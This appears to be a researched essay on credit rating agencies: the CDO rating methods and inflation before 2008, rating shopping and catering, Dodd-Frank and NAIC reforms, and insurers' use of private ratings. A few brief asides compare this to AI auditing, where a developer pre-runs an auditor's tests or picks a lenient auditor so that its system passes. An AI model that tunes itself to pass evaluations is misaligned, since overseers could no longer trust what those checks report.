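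The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) went further in 1975, when it tied brokerage firms' capital requirements to the ratings of the bonds they held. It feared that agencies would inflate ratings because the firms wanted high ones, so it accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", at first Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. No statute set out how an agency could qualify. The main requirement was that the principal users of ratings already considered the agency credible, which was very hard for a new agency to show. The SEC had recognized four more agencies by 1991, but only the original three remained by the end of 2000. The economist Lawrence White told the Senate that recognition had become a barrier to entry.

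In the 1970s, the agencies also switched from charging investors for access to ratings to charging the sellers of bonds. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, the seller chose the agency that rated its bond.

Later rules let money market funds buy securities that two recognized agencies had rated in the top two short-term categories. A 1984 law let federally chartered institutions invest in mortgage securities with one of the two highest ratings, and in 1989 the government let pension funds buy asset-backed securities rated A or higher.

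The rule that mattered most for CDOs came in 2001. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, regulators revised their capital standards after several banks lost money on subprime securitizations, in response to those losses. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University describes the rule's aim as encouraging securitization without encouraging risk-taking. The rule based each tranche's risk weight on its rating. A bank multiplied the tranche's value by this weight and held capital equal to at least 8% of the result.

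| What the bank holds | Risk weight | Capital per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary home mortgages | 50% | $4.00 |
| Tranches rated AAA or AA | 20% | $1.60 |
| Tranches rated A | 50% | $4.00 |
| Tranches rated BBB | 100% | $8.00 |
| Tranches rated BB | 200% | $16.00 |

A bank with $4 of capital could therefore hold $100 of mortgages or $250 of AAA tranches backed by similar mortgages. A 1.6% fall in the value of those tranches would wipe out the capital behind them. Some of this reduction in required capital was reasonable, because junior tranches take the first losses. But the regulator had left the rating agency to judge whether the junior tranches were thick enough to justify all of it.

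### The rating as a license

In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, Partnoy (1999) compares bond ratings with Michelin stars and film reviews, and argues that rules of the kind described above make a rating different by turning it into a license. Issuers pay for the rating because it lets them sell to buyers whom the law would otherwise bar from the bond or require to hold more capital against it. A restaurant guide that praises bad restaurants loses its readers, but a rating agency can keep selling ratings after they have stopped being informative, because a bank that distrusts an AAA rating still gets the 20% risk weight.

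The law shielded the agencies from other kinds of discipline. A securities rule exempted them from liability for misstatements in registration documents, and courts accepted their argument that ratings were merely opinions. In 1999 one judge held that an investor's reliance on ratings was "not reasonable", although regulators were relying on the same ratings. When Congress gave the SEC oversight of the agencies in 2006, it forbade the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

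The license argument only partly explains what the agencies sold. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, note that the rules seldom distinguished AAA from AA, yet issuers typically put 70% to 85% of a deal into AAA tranches and created few AA ones. Regulation can explain demand for high ratings, but hardly such a strong preference for the highest. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that investors may have treated only AAA as riskless, as a rule of thumb.

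Many buyers also needed the information in ratings. Pension funds and university endowments often lacked the staff to analyze every security, and a former Moody's managing director acknowledged that investors generally could not obtain loan-by-loan data. Ratings therefore served as both a regulatory license and a substitute for analysis, and both uses made errors harmful.

### How a CDO got its rating

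The bank arranging a CDO sent the agency a proposed structure, often before buying all the assets. Griffin and Tang (2009) describe the next steps in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*

The analyst first assigned every asset a probability of default, a maturity and a recovery rate, which is the share of its value that investors would get back after a default. For a pool of mortgage securities, the analyst took the default probabilities from the securities' existing ratings, and nobody re-examined the underlying loans.

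The analyst then set the correlations and ran a simulation, usually with a method called the Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, each asset *i* receives a random score

*X*ᵢ = √*ρ* · *Z* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *ε*ᵢ

where *Z* is a random number shared by the whole pool, like the state of the economy, and *ε*ᵢ is specific to the asset. Both follow the standard bell curve. The asset defaults if its score falls below a cutoff chosen to match its default probability *p*. A higher *ρ* gives the shared number more influence, so defaults bunch together. (This *ρ* is the correlation between scores, which is not the same number as the correlation between defaults in the two-bond example.) After perhaps 10,000 runs, the analyst has a distribution of losses.

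The analyst then used the distribution to size the tranche. Each agency published a maximum default probability for each rating and maturity. Fitch's was 0.08% for a seven-year CDO tranche rated AAA. The analyst found the smallest loss that the pool had no more than that probability of exceeding, which S&P called the scenario default rate. If it was 30%, up to 70% of the deal could be rated AAA under the model.

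For a very large pool of identical assets with recovery rate *R* and permitted default probability *D*, the scenario default rate has a closed form:

(1 − *R*) · Φ( [Φ⁻¹(*p*) + √*ρ* · Φ⁻¹(1 − *D*)] / √(1 − *ρ*) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. The next table applies the formula to an invented pool with *p* = 20%, *R* = 40% and *D* = 0.1%.

| Correlation *ρ* | Largest AAA tranche |
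|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 74% |
| 0.10 | 67% |
| 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.30 | 49% |

Lowering the assumed correlation between loan defaults from 0.20 to 0.05 makes 18% more of the deal AAA without changing any of the loans. The analyst cannot observe this correlation directly, and the bank arranging the deal earns more if the analyst assumes it is low.

The bank also supplied a cash-flow analysis, which estimated how large a loss each tranche could withstand under various interest rates, recovery rates and patterns of default. To qualify for AAA, a tranche had to withstand a default rate higher than the AAA scenario default rate. A committee of analysts and managers then voted on the rating and could depart from the model.

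Banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they usually knew the model's result before they applied and could adjust the deal until it passed. If the bank and the agency still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and take the deal to another agency. An AI developer that can run an auditor's tests in advance could similarly adjust its system until it passes, although this parallel is an inference.

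### More AAA than the model allowed

Griffin and Tang obtained the records of one agency, which their later work identifies as S&P, for 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. They found that the agency's model was conventional. Their own simple simulation, using average inputs, allowed 58% of the typical deal to be rated AAA, compared with 63% in the agency's model, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.82.

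The ratings did not follow the model closely. The model allowed an average AAA share of 63.4%, but the agency gave AAA ratings to 75.5%, a difference of 12.1 percentage points. The agency's share was higher than the model's in 84% of deals. The gap was largest in the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, where the model allowed 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 points. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing. The final AAA share was therefore similar from deal to deal, whatever the pool contained.

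Agencies had always said that committees considered factors outside the model, such as an experienced manager, insurance or a standby line of credit. Griffin and Tang tested these factors and found that together they explained almost none of the variation in the adjustments. The cash-flow analysis didn't explain it either in the 408 deals for which they had its results. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades by July 2009. Each additional 10 points of adjustment multiplied the odds of a more severe downgrade by about 1.2 to 1.4, depending on the controls. If the committees had been adding useful knowledge, larger adjustments should have been followed by milder downgrades.

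The authors also found that the agency departed from its published default standards. Until about April 2007, roughly 92% of the AAA ratings met only the standard for AA. After that date, nearly all new deals met the AAA standard, but later reports on older deals still used the looser one. They found no announcement of the change. They estimate that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed both its model and its published standards.

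This study is strong evidence that the inflation did not come only from a faulty model, since much of it occurred after the model had run. It is weaker evidence about motive. The study cannot rule out that the committees saw some unrecorded feature, though that feature would also have to predict bad performance. The model results also come from the first monitoring report after the sale rather than from the day of the rating, which is a small timing problem.

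### Two departments, one model

Griffin and Tang studied that gap in time in a separate paper, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, by comparing two departments of the same agency. The ratings department dealt with the banks and helped bring in business. The surveillance department monitored deals after the sale. Both used the same model, so any difference in their results had to come from the inputs. The sample was 355 CDOs whose first surveillance report appeared within 180 days of the rating.

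Surveillance was more pessimistic. Its measure of correlation was higher in 58.6% of deals and lower in 38.9%, with an average increase of about 15%. It judged the collateral at least one notch worse in 36.8% of deals and at least one notch better in 9.9%. The AAA scenario default rate rose by 1.6 percentage points from an average of 32.5%. By surveillance's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test, and the agency had not downgraded those tranches by the time of the report.

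The differences persisted among pools that were already complete and among deals from before 2007. This counts against two innocent explanations, that the pools changed as managers bought the remaining assets and that the mortgage market worsened in 2007. Larger increases in the correlation measure also predicted worse downgrades, but changes in the assessed quality of the collateral did not.

This design comes closest to isolating the effect of incentives, because the agency, the model and almost all the available information were the same. The effect it finds is much smaller than the 12.1-point adjustment. The analysts' assumptions were biased, but the committee's discretion added far more AAA than that bias did.

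### Shopping and catering

An issuer can obtain an inflated rating even if every agency is honest, by asking several for preliminary ratings and publishing only the most favorable. This practice is called rating shopping. An agency may also relax its standards to keep an issuer's business, which economists call catering. If issuers had to disclose every rating they requested, investors could correct for shopping, but disclosure would not reveal that an agency had relaxed its standards.

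Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for ratings shopping in 534 CDOs from 2005 to 2007, which held 30,499 structured securities. If a security has only one rating, other agencies might have rated it lower. After adjusting for type and date, they found that securities with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely than those with three to have been downgraded by January 2008. Among securities first rated AAA, the gap between those with one rating and those with two was 13.8 points. Securities rated only by S&P did worst. S&P's model for company debt had assumed no correlation between firms in different industries, an assumption that analysts at the bank Wachovia called "outdated and implausible" in 2005. But more than 80% of the securities had two or three ratings, so Benmelech and Dlugosz doubt that shopping caused the collapse.

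Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, reached a different result with a larger market and a longer record, covering 2,790 CDOs with $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches. Where both Moody's and S&P rated a tranche and at least one rated it AAA, they agreed on 96.3% of the capital. Investors apparently valued the second opinion, since they demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on deals with only one of the two ratings. Yet the deals with both ratings performed worse. The odds of a breach serious enough to trigger an "event of default" were roughly a third as high for deals with one rating as for deals with two. If issuers were only shopping for favorable ratings, deals with both ratings should have performed better, because they had satisfied two independent judges.

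Benmelech and Dlugosz followed the securities inside the CDOs only until January 2008, before most of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs' own tranches until June 2010, which makes their evidence more relevant to CDO ratings. Because only about 11% of their deals had a single rating, they also tested catering directly.

Across 716 CDOs with inputs from both Moody's and S&P, the agencies' default probabilities for the same deal differed by an average of 30.3% and their correlations by 57.2%. In a common model, those differences changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%. The published ratings still matched because the stricter agency adjusted its result toward the other's. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its result upward by about 7%. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient, Moody's adjusted its result by about 3.5%.

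Adjustments by either agency predicted later downgrades, which makes it less likely that both committees had simply noticed the same good feature of the deal. Where S&P had originally been more pessimistic about a pool, it later downgraded the deal further than Moody's did. The agencies seem to have returned to their models' original results. A former Moody's manager described the pressure to the crisis commission, saying that when he refused one questionable deal, the banker hired another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

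These results suggest that more competition among rating agencies does not help as long as the issuer chooses the agency, because each entrant gives the issuer another agency to turn to. White's complaint about barriers to entry suggests the opposite. An AI developer that chose and paid its own outside auditor would have similar leverage over that auditor.

### A coding error at Moody's

In 2006 banks began selling constant proportion debt obligations. Each one sold insurance against defaults by large companies, used leverage to increase its bets, and promised its own investors a return two percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to one another. Moody's had no model for these products, so it wrote one and rated the first issue Aaa, its equivalent of AAA.

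According to the SEC (2010), a Moody's analyst in New York found a coding error in Moody's model in January 2007 while checking why an investment bank's model gave a different result. The error had raised the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches and affected notes from 11 issuers, worth just under $1 billion. Moody's corrected the code in February, but in April a committee of senior staff in Europe voted to leave the ratings unchanged.

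The committee's reasons had little to do with credit. The notes were performing well, so a downgrade would have been hard to explain without revealing the error. The members also worried about bad press, investors who had relied on the ratings, and vindicating a competitor that had criticized them. One member had written that he would rather accept gentler assumptions than allow "a hint that the model has a bug". Moody's written principles prohibited weighing such concerns.

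The committee began to downgrade the notes in January 2008, citing market conditions. The *Financial Times* revealed the bug that May. Moody's then investigated, and it dismissed three managers. The SEC did not bring a fraud case because it was unsure whether US law applied to a committee that had met in France and Britain.

The mistake was innocent, and the sum was small by the standards of the market. Incentives prolonged the error, though they did not create it. Everyone also depended on the agency's candor. The error surfaced only because someone outside the agency had built a second model of the same product and got different results. Regulators had no such model, and if the bank had used Moody's software, there would have been nothing to compare.

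### Incentives, models, data and the housing crash

Benmelech and Dlugosz measured how badly the ratings failed. Moody's downgraded 36,346 structured tranches in 2007 and the first nine months of 2008, and nearly a third of them had been rated AAA. The average downgrade was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. In 2002, when Moody's downgraded 30% of its corporate bonds, the average was 1.8 notches.

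Companies also pay for their own ratings, so the issuer-pays model alone cannot explain the failure of structured finance ratings. But a bank could redesign a structured product until it got the desired rating, and Benmelech and Dlugosz cite industry research that issuers rarely shop for corporate ratings. The comparison shows that something specific to structured products went wrong, but not whether the cause was the agencies' motives or their models.

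Griffin and Tang's data on 916 deals help answer that question if one compares the size of the adjustments with the later downgrades for each type of CDO.

| Assets in the pool | Average adjustment to AAA share | AAA ratings later downgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly mortgage securities | 8.1 points | 78.6% |
| Company bonds | 10.4 points | 24.0% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 14.7 points | 63.0% |
| Company loans | 16.0 points | 30.0% |

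Among CDOs of the same type, those with larger adjustments did worse, but the agency was least generous with mortgage CDOs, which failed most often. Discretion in the final step therefore cannot explain most of the mortgage collapse. The larger errors were probably already in the model's inputs, particularly the ratings of the mortgage securities and the assumed links between them.

Losses on the 2006 deals are consistent with the simulations by Coval and colleagues. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, just under 10% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated Aaa failed to pay principal as promised, as did more than 80% of those it rated Baa. More than 80% of the Aaa tranches of CDOs built from such securities also failed. The AAA securities in the first layer mostly paid as promised, but the second layer, the CDOs, magnified the errors in the first.

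The inputs were so wrong partly because data was scarce. The United States had not seen a national fall in nominal house prices since the Great Depression, and prices rose by an average of about 4% a year across the 1,250 economic scenarios in one Moody's mortgage model. But scarce data should make an analyst less confident, and the gap between Moody's and S&P's correlations was a sign that nobody knew the right number. The agencies also left some available information unused. Griffin and Tang cite *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (2010), by Adam Ashcraft, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and James Vickery, as showing that agencies failed to incorporate simple information into their ratings of mortgage securities. The same research found that standards declined between 2005 and 2007. Missing data doesn't easily explain that decline, but growing commercial pressure could, as could models that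 had fallen behind a changing market.

The agencies described the crash as a shock that virtually nobody had anticipated, but there were warnings. The size of the crash did surprise most people, with national house prices down 31% by early 2009. In October 2006, however, a separate Moody's subsidiary forecast that prices would probably fall nationally in 2007, with double-digit declines in nearly 20 metropolitan areas. By late February 2007, an index of BBB mortgage securities had lost almost a third of its value, about eight months before Moody's downgraded large numbers of comparable tranches. These warnings came too late for most of the deals of 2005 and 2006, so they do not show that the original ratings were dishonest.

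Moody's carried out its first mass downgrade of subprime mortgage securities on July 10, 2007. It then rated another $51 billion of CDOs and gave 88% of that amount its highest grade.

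## What happened when rating rules were changed after 2008

After the crash, lawmakers and regulators tried to fix several parts of the rating system. In July 2010, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which removed ratings from federal rules and made the agencies easier to sue. The SEC let agencies that the issuer had not hired see the data on each new deal. The European Union put the agencies under a single supervisor. The federal changes did not bind US insurance regulators, who answer to the states, but they had already replaced ratings for one class of assets with estimates that the regulators themselves paid for.

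### Taking ratings out of federal rules

Section 939A of Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to find every rule that relied on credit ratings and replace the ratings with another standard of creditworthiness. The Comptroller of the Currency now expects a national bank to do its own analysis of whether a borrower can pay. For tranches, bank regulators replaced the table of ratings with a formula that uses the capital charge on the underlying loans, the share of those loans in arrears, and the tranche's place in the order of losses.

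Before the reform, ratings mattered most for bonds on the border of investment grade. If such a bond had one rating above the line and one below it, the company could pay for a third, usually from Fitch, to break the tie. *The Game Changer* (2021) reports that companies near the line sought a third rating less often after the reform, and that bond prices reacted less when they got one. *Credit ratings and management earnings forecasts* (2025) finds that bond investors paid more attention to companies' own forecasts after the Comptroller's rule changed, which suggests that they looked elsewhere for information. Both results concern company bonds, for which investors have plenty of other information, and may not hold for tranches.

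The SEC's rule 17g-5, in force since 2010, was aimed at rating shopping. The bank arranging a structured product must post everything it gives the hired agency on a website that other agencies can access, so that a stricter rival can publish its own rating. But such ratings have stayed rare. Nobody pays for them, and a rival that publishes one risks offending banks whose business it wants.

The European Union began registering agencies under a 2009 law, and since 2011 the European Securities and Markets Authority has supervised them directly, with power to fine them or withdraw their registration. Amendments in 2013 required issuers of structured products to hire at least two agencies and limited how long one agency could keep rating an issuer's re-securitizations. A second rating makes ratings shopping harder but does not stop catering, which occurred before the crisis even in CDOs with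 two ratings. The limit on re-securitizations applied to few deals, because investors had largely abandoned them by then.

### Making the agencies easier to sue

Before Dodd-Frank, an investor who sued a rating agency had to prove that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate. Under the act, the investor need only show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. Section 939G also made agencies liable as experts for any rating that an issuer included in its registration documents.

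Section 939G failed immediately. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, the market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for structured products. The agencies' refusal was enough to defeat the provision because the market still could not work without them.

The lower bar for lawsuits changed ratings, but not in the way Congress intended. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared company bond ratings before and after July 2010, using data from 2006 to 2012. With other factors held constant, the odds that a bond was rated below investment grade rose by a factor of 1.19. The odds of a "false warning", a rating below investment grade on a bond that did not default within a year, rose by a factor of 1.84. Downgrades also became less informative. The average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank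 from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%.

The proposed explanation is that an agency can expect a lawsuit if a highly rated company fails, but nobody sues over a rating that was too low. Agencies therefore bias their ratings downward regardless of what they know, and investors learn to discount the downgrades. The effects were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P therefore had more future income to protect.

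The count of false warnings is the weakest of these measures. Most bonds below investment grade do not default in any given year, even when the rating is fair, and defaults fell sharply as the economy recovered, which the study's controls may not fully capture. The weaker market reaction is harder to attribute to these causes. Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024), in *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act*, find, more favorably, that companies' financial fundamentals explain their ratings better after the act than before. The two findings are compatible, because an agency that fears a lawsuit has reason to rely on figures it can defend in court, and a rating that closely follows published figures gives investors little new information.

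The new rules also had drawbacks for borrowers. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, estimate that low-rated companies, for which another downgrade would be expensive, cut their borrowing and investment relative to similar unrated companies.

### Loan-backed CDOs in the pandemic

Dimitrov and colleagues left structured products out of their study because too much else had changed in that market. The pandemic later tested the ratings of these products. By then, many CDOs held loans to low-rated companies, and in the spring of 2020 the agencies downgraded many of those loans. If the tranches had been sized to the limit of what the models allowed, as is usual, many of them should have been downgraded too.

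In *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?*, Griffin and Nickerson (2020) followed 1,185 of these CDOs, with $591 billion of securities outstanding. Between March and August, Moody's and S&P downgraded about a quarter of the loans but only about 2% of the tranches. By August, 8% of AAA tranches failed S&P's own main modeling test, but S&P had not downgraded any of them or put any on watch. Griffin and Nickerson estimate that Moody's should have downgraded 9.2% of its Aaa tranches, based on its published statements about how its ratings respond to worse collateral.

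The CDO managers had also learned how to improve their results in the models. They sold low-rated loans and bought loans that matured sooner, to which the models assign a lower chance of default. Griffin and Nickerson doubt that two three-year loans in succession are safer than one six-year loan, as the model assumes. Without the sales of risky loans, the failure rate on S&P's test would have been 17.25%. S&P had also loosened its criteria in 2019, and under the earlier criteria 13.4% would have failed.

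The AAA tranches did not default during the pandemic, so the agencies' restraint did not visibly harm investors. This fits the simulations by Coval and colleagues, in which the senior tranche of an ordinary CDO withstands large errors. But even after a decade of new liability and supervision, the agencies were still overriding their models in the issuers' favor, as S&P's committees had done before 2007. The researchers who found this could not establish why.

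### A regulator that bought its own estimates

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the US state regulators, challenged the issuer-pays arrangement most directly. It sorted bonds into six classes by rating, and a life insurer had to hold capital equal to 0.4% of a bond's book value in the safest class and 30% in the riskiest. By 2009 the rating agencies had downgraded so many mortgage securities that the capital required against them was about to quadruple within a year, when insurers could hardly raise capital.

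The NAIC stopped using ratings for mortgage securities without government backing. It took bids from twenty firms and hired PIMCO, a bond manager, to estimate losses on roughly 18,000 securities backed by home loans. In 2010 it hired another manager, BlackRock, to do the same for securities backed by commercial mortgages, and in 2016 BlackRock took over the home-loan securities too. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, and Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, studied the effects of this change.

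For each security, the firm projected the loss of principal in several scenarios for the economy and property prices, then averaged the losses, weighted by probability. It subtracted this expected loss from the face value to get an "intrinsic value", so a security with an expected loss of 12% had an intrinsic value of $88 per $100 of face value. The NAIC then set the capital charge according to how far the insurer's book value exceeded the intrinsic value. The table applies the rules for life insurers to the security in this example.

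| Value in the insurer's books | Excess over intrinsic value | Capital charge | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 12% of book value | 10% | $10.00 |
| $90 | 2.2% of book value | 1.3% | $1.17 |
| $88 | none | 0.4% | $0.35 |

Accounting rules had required insurers to write most of these securities down to their market price, which was usually a little below the intrinsic value, so most holdings qualified for the lowest capital charge. The NAIC reasoned that an insurer that had already recorded a loss should not also have to hold capital against it.

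The rule is flawed because capital is supposed to cover losses beyond the expected ones. Becker and Opp compare two bonds with a face value of $100. One has an equal chance of paying in full if the economy does well or nothing if it does badly, while the other always pays half. Both have an intrinsic value of $50. An insurer that carries them at that value needs almost no capital for either, even though it could lose the full $50 on the first and cannot lose anything on the second. The rule would be reasonable for a large collection of independent risks, but mortgage securities tend to fail together.

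By 2012, insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital against their mortgage securities, instead of the $19.36 billion the rating-based rules would have required. Two companies, MetLife and TIAA, accounted for $3 billion of the saving.

Insurers then bought riskier securities. The investment-grade share of their purchases of new commercial mortgage securities, by value, fell from 92.5% in the two years before the change to 47.0% in the two years after. For corporate bonds, which the change did not affect, the share fell only from 91.3% to 89.1%. Insurers with the smallest capital cushions shifted the most toward riskier securities.

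The later paper follows the industry to 2015 and finds that most of the added risk came from securities that insurers already owned and no longer had a reason to sell. The share of their mortgage securities rated below investment grade rose from 22% in 2009 to 34% in 2015, while the share among their other bonds stayed near 5%. New purchases contributed less, because few new mortgage securities came to market. The NAIC's charges rise in steps, so the paper also compares securities just above and just below a step. Life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a security that had crossed into a higher charge, which makes it hard to attribute the pattern to a general change in appetite for risk.

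Paying for the estimates removed the conflict of interest, as intended. Becker and Opp looked for signs that PIMCO and BlackRock had favored securities they owned, and found none. The estimates predicted defaults no better than ratings did, though they contained some information that ratings and prices lacked. The damage came from the formula the NAIC had designed to convert the estimates into capital requirements. It would have been just as lenient if the estimates had been perfect.

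The leniency may have been deliberate. Large life insurers gained the most, which suggests they influenced the rules, but regulators may also have wanted to stop insurers from dumping securities in a falling market. That motive could justify temporary relief on old holdings, but Becker and colleagues see no reason the relief should have covered new purchases.

### Ratings that few people see

The NAIC continued to accept ratings for most other bonds, but in 2021 it replaced its six classes with twenty. Under the old scale, bonds rated AAA and A− carried the same capital charge, so insurers favored the riskier bonds in each class, which had higher yields. The new scale set higher charges for the riskier bonds within each old class. The charge on a BB− bond, for example, rose from 4.46% to 6.02%, while the charge on a BB+ bond fell from 4.46% to 3.15%.

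An insurer facing a higher capital charge could buy safer bonds or get a better rating for the same ones. Many used private ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and chosen investors but which count toward capital just as public ones do. *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), a working paper by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, documents how fast they spread. As Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) summarize it, life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds rose from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12.2% of their bond portfolios. Smaller agencies supplied most of the growth. According to International Monetary Fund figures reported by Institutional Investor, the number of private securities rated by specialized firms rose from roughly 2,000 in 2019 to about 7,000 in 2023, while the number rated by the three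 large agencies stayed at about 1,000.

Insurers attribute the growth in private ratings to the need to keep borrowers' information confidential. Drexler and Polacek (2026) tested that explanation in *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago study. If confidentiality were the motive, insurers that lost from the new scale of charges should have used private ratings about as much as those that gained. Among large insurers, those that lost used them more, starting in 2018, the year after the NAIC disclosed the new charges.

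The gap between losers and gainers peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025. The paper links this to the NAIC's disclosure rules. Since 2022 an insurer has had to give the NAIC the rating agency's written reasons for each private rating, and since 2024 an insurer that fails to do so has faced a capital charge of 23.8%. The rules may have discouraged the worst abuses, but total holdings kept growing, so the gap could also have closed because the other insurers caught up.

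### Are private ratings inflated?

The Columbia paper found that privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated bonds of the same grade. The Royal Gazette notes that the loss rates were still below 1%, in fairly benign years. Agencies also downgraded the privately rated bonds less often.

Drexler and Polacek found a larger difference among investment-grade bonds that insurers bought from 2020 to 2024. Privately rated bonds defaulted at 0.43% a year, compared with 0.09% for publicly rated ones. Below investment grade, the rates were about equal, at 0.80% and 0.87%. They counted a bond as defaulted when an insurer reported it in the NAIC's lowest class. Since a bond's class usually follows its rating, a lenient agency could delay its move to that class, so the true gap may be wider.

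They also found that buyers were not deceived. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than comparable publicly rated ones, about the difference expected from three rating notches. Up to about 0.47 points of this compensated holders for bonds that were harder to sell. Once they controlled for the interest rate, knowing that a rating was private no longer helped to predict default. The market had priced the risk correctly, and only the capital rule failed to reflect it. For these buyers, unlike many before 2007, the rating could be purely a license in Partnoy's sense.

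The regulators' own evidence is thinner. In 2024, NAIC analysts compared private ratings with the grades that the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office gave the same securities. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reports that the private ratings were much higher, and that the analysts warned that relying on them could leave insurers short of capital. But the comparison covered only 109 securities, and the NAIC later withdrew it. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* reports a similar warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, that private ratings appeared to be "systematically" inflated.

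KBRA, a rating agency with a commercial interest in the answer, published the most detailed rebuttal. Cox and colleagues object that the Columbia paper measures accounting write-downs rather than defaults, and counts a one-dollar write-down the same as a loss of millions. The data do not identify which agency rated each bond. The paper also infers from the write-downs that ratings are inflated by two notches and applies this to every private rating, although its strongest results come from bonds below investment grade, which make up about a tenth of the total. Even with that adjustment, required capital would rise by only about $4 billion, or 0.5% of the capital the industry has, lowering its average capital ratio from 868% to 830%.

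Some of these objections are sound. The two-notch figure is an assumption, and the $4 billion estimate depends on it. The Chicago study partly answers the complaint about write-downs, since it uses a measure closer to default and also finds a gap. But that gap is in investment-grade bonds, where KBRA considers the Columbia evidence weakest, and not in the riskier bonds, where the Columbia evidence is strongest. With only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds, neither study can settle which bonds have inflated ratings.

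KBRA's comparison with the whole industry's capital is less reassuring because the holdings are concentrated. According to the *Financial Times* column, privately rated assets make up 12% of insurers' portfolios overall, but 24% at Athene, 28% at NZC Capital and 36% at Everlake, all owned by investment firms. Other evidence suggests the industry as a whole could cope. S&P told regulators in June 2026 that insurers could manage stress in private credit under the scenarios it had examined. In *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency*, Powell and Morris (2026) test whether insurers with more private credit are financially weaker, and argue for a calibrated response. Ratings can be inflated even if the industry is solvent, since an insurer may easily be able to afford the loss of a bond rated two notches too high.

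### The power to overrule a rating

In August 2024 the NAIC adopted a rule that lets its valuation office challenge a rating it considers an unreasonable measure of risk. Sources disagree about whether the rule is in force. Drexler and Polacek and Private Debt Investor's *NAIC eyes new framework for regulatory credit ratings* give January 1, 2026 as its effective date, but in June 2026 KBRA's *Private Credit* described the January start as delayed. The NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026) resolve most of the conflict by recording a report that the ability to exercise this discretion "is operational". The investment manager IR+M specifies in *Heard in the Hallways* (2026) that this refers to the technology. Most likely, the rule formally took effect in January but the NAIC could not use the power until the summer. The report that the power is operational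 does not establish that the NAIC has used it.

Supervision of the agencies is further behind. In a brief defending the new power, the NAIC concedes that it has relied on agencies "with no oversight", since any agency with SEC recognition could apply. In May 2026 it proposed to test their ratings and, in persistent cases, to stop accepting them. According to Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *NAIC Report*, commenters questioned whether the NAIC or the SEC should regulate agencies and warned of disruption if the NAIC dropped one. The NAIC assured them it would not dictate methods and sent the plan back for revision.

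A breach in June 2026 showed how much the NAIC still depends on the rating agencies. Recamara (2026), in *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach*, reports that hackers broke into one of the NAIC's systems and some agencies paused their data feeds in response. The NAIC then had to stop assigning grades to new investments, and the feeds did not fully resume until mid-August.

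### Which repairs changed behavior

Removing the legal benefit of a rating reduced demand for favorable ratings, at least among companies near the investment-grade line. Legal liability made agencies more cautious but did less to improve their accuracy. The disclosure rule for structured products enabled rival agencies to contradict a rating but gave them no incentive to do so.

The insurers' history suggests that who pays for a rating matters less than critics of the issuer-pays model assumed. PIMCO and BlackRock worked for the regulator and had no evident bias, yet insurers still took more risk because the formula made it cheap. Drexler and Polacek say the investor pays for private ratings, which should favor caution, but an insurer that wants a lower capital charge wants a high rating as much as any issuer does. The SEC had feared this in 1975. When the NAIC made its scale finer, it closed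 one way of holding extra risk at no extra cost and gave insurers a stronger reason to use another. An AI law that imposed lighter duties on systems that did well in audits would create a similar demand for lenient auditors, whoever paid them, though this is an inference from finance.

The NAIC now aims to make insurers that own every tranche of a loan pool hold at least as much capital as if they owned the loans directly, Baysinger and colleagues explain. From the end of 2026, it will apply new capital charges to CDOs, ranging from 0.04% for the highest-rated tranches to 92.56% for the lowest, plus a surcharge on some thin tranches. It still plans to rely on the rating agencies for the grades.

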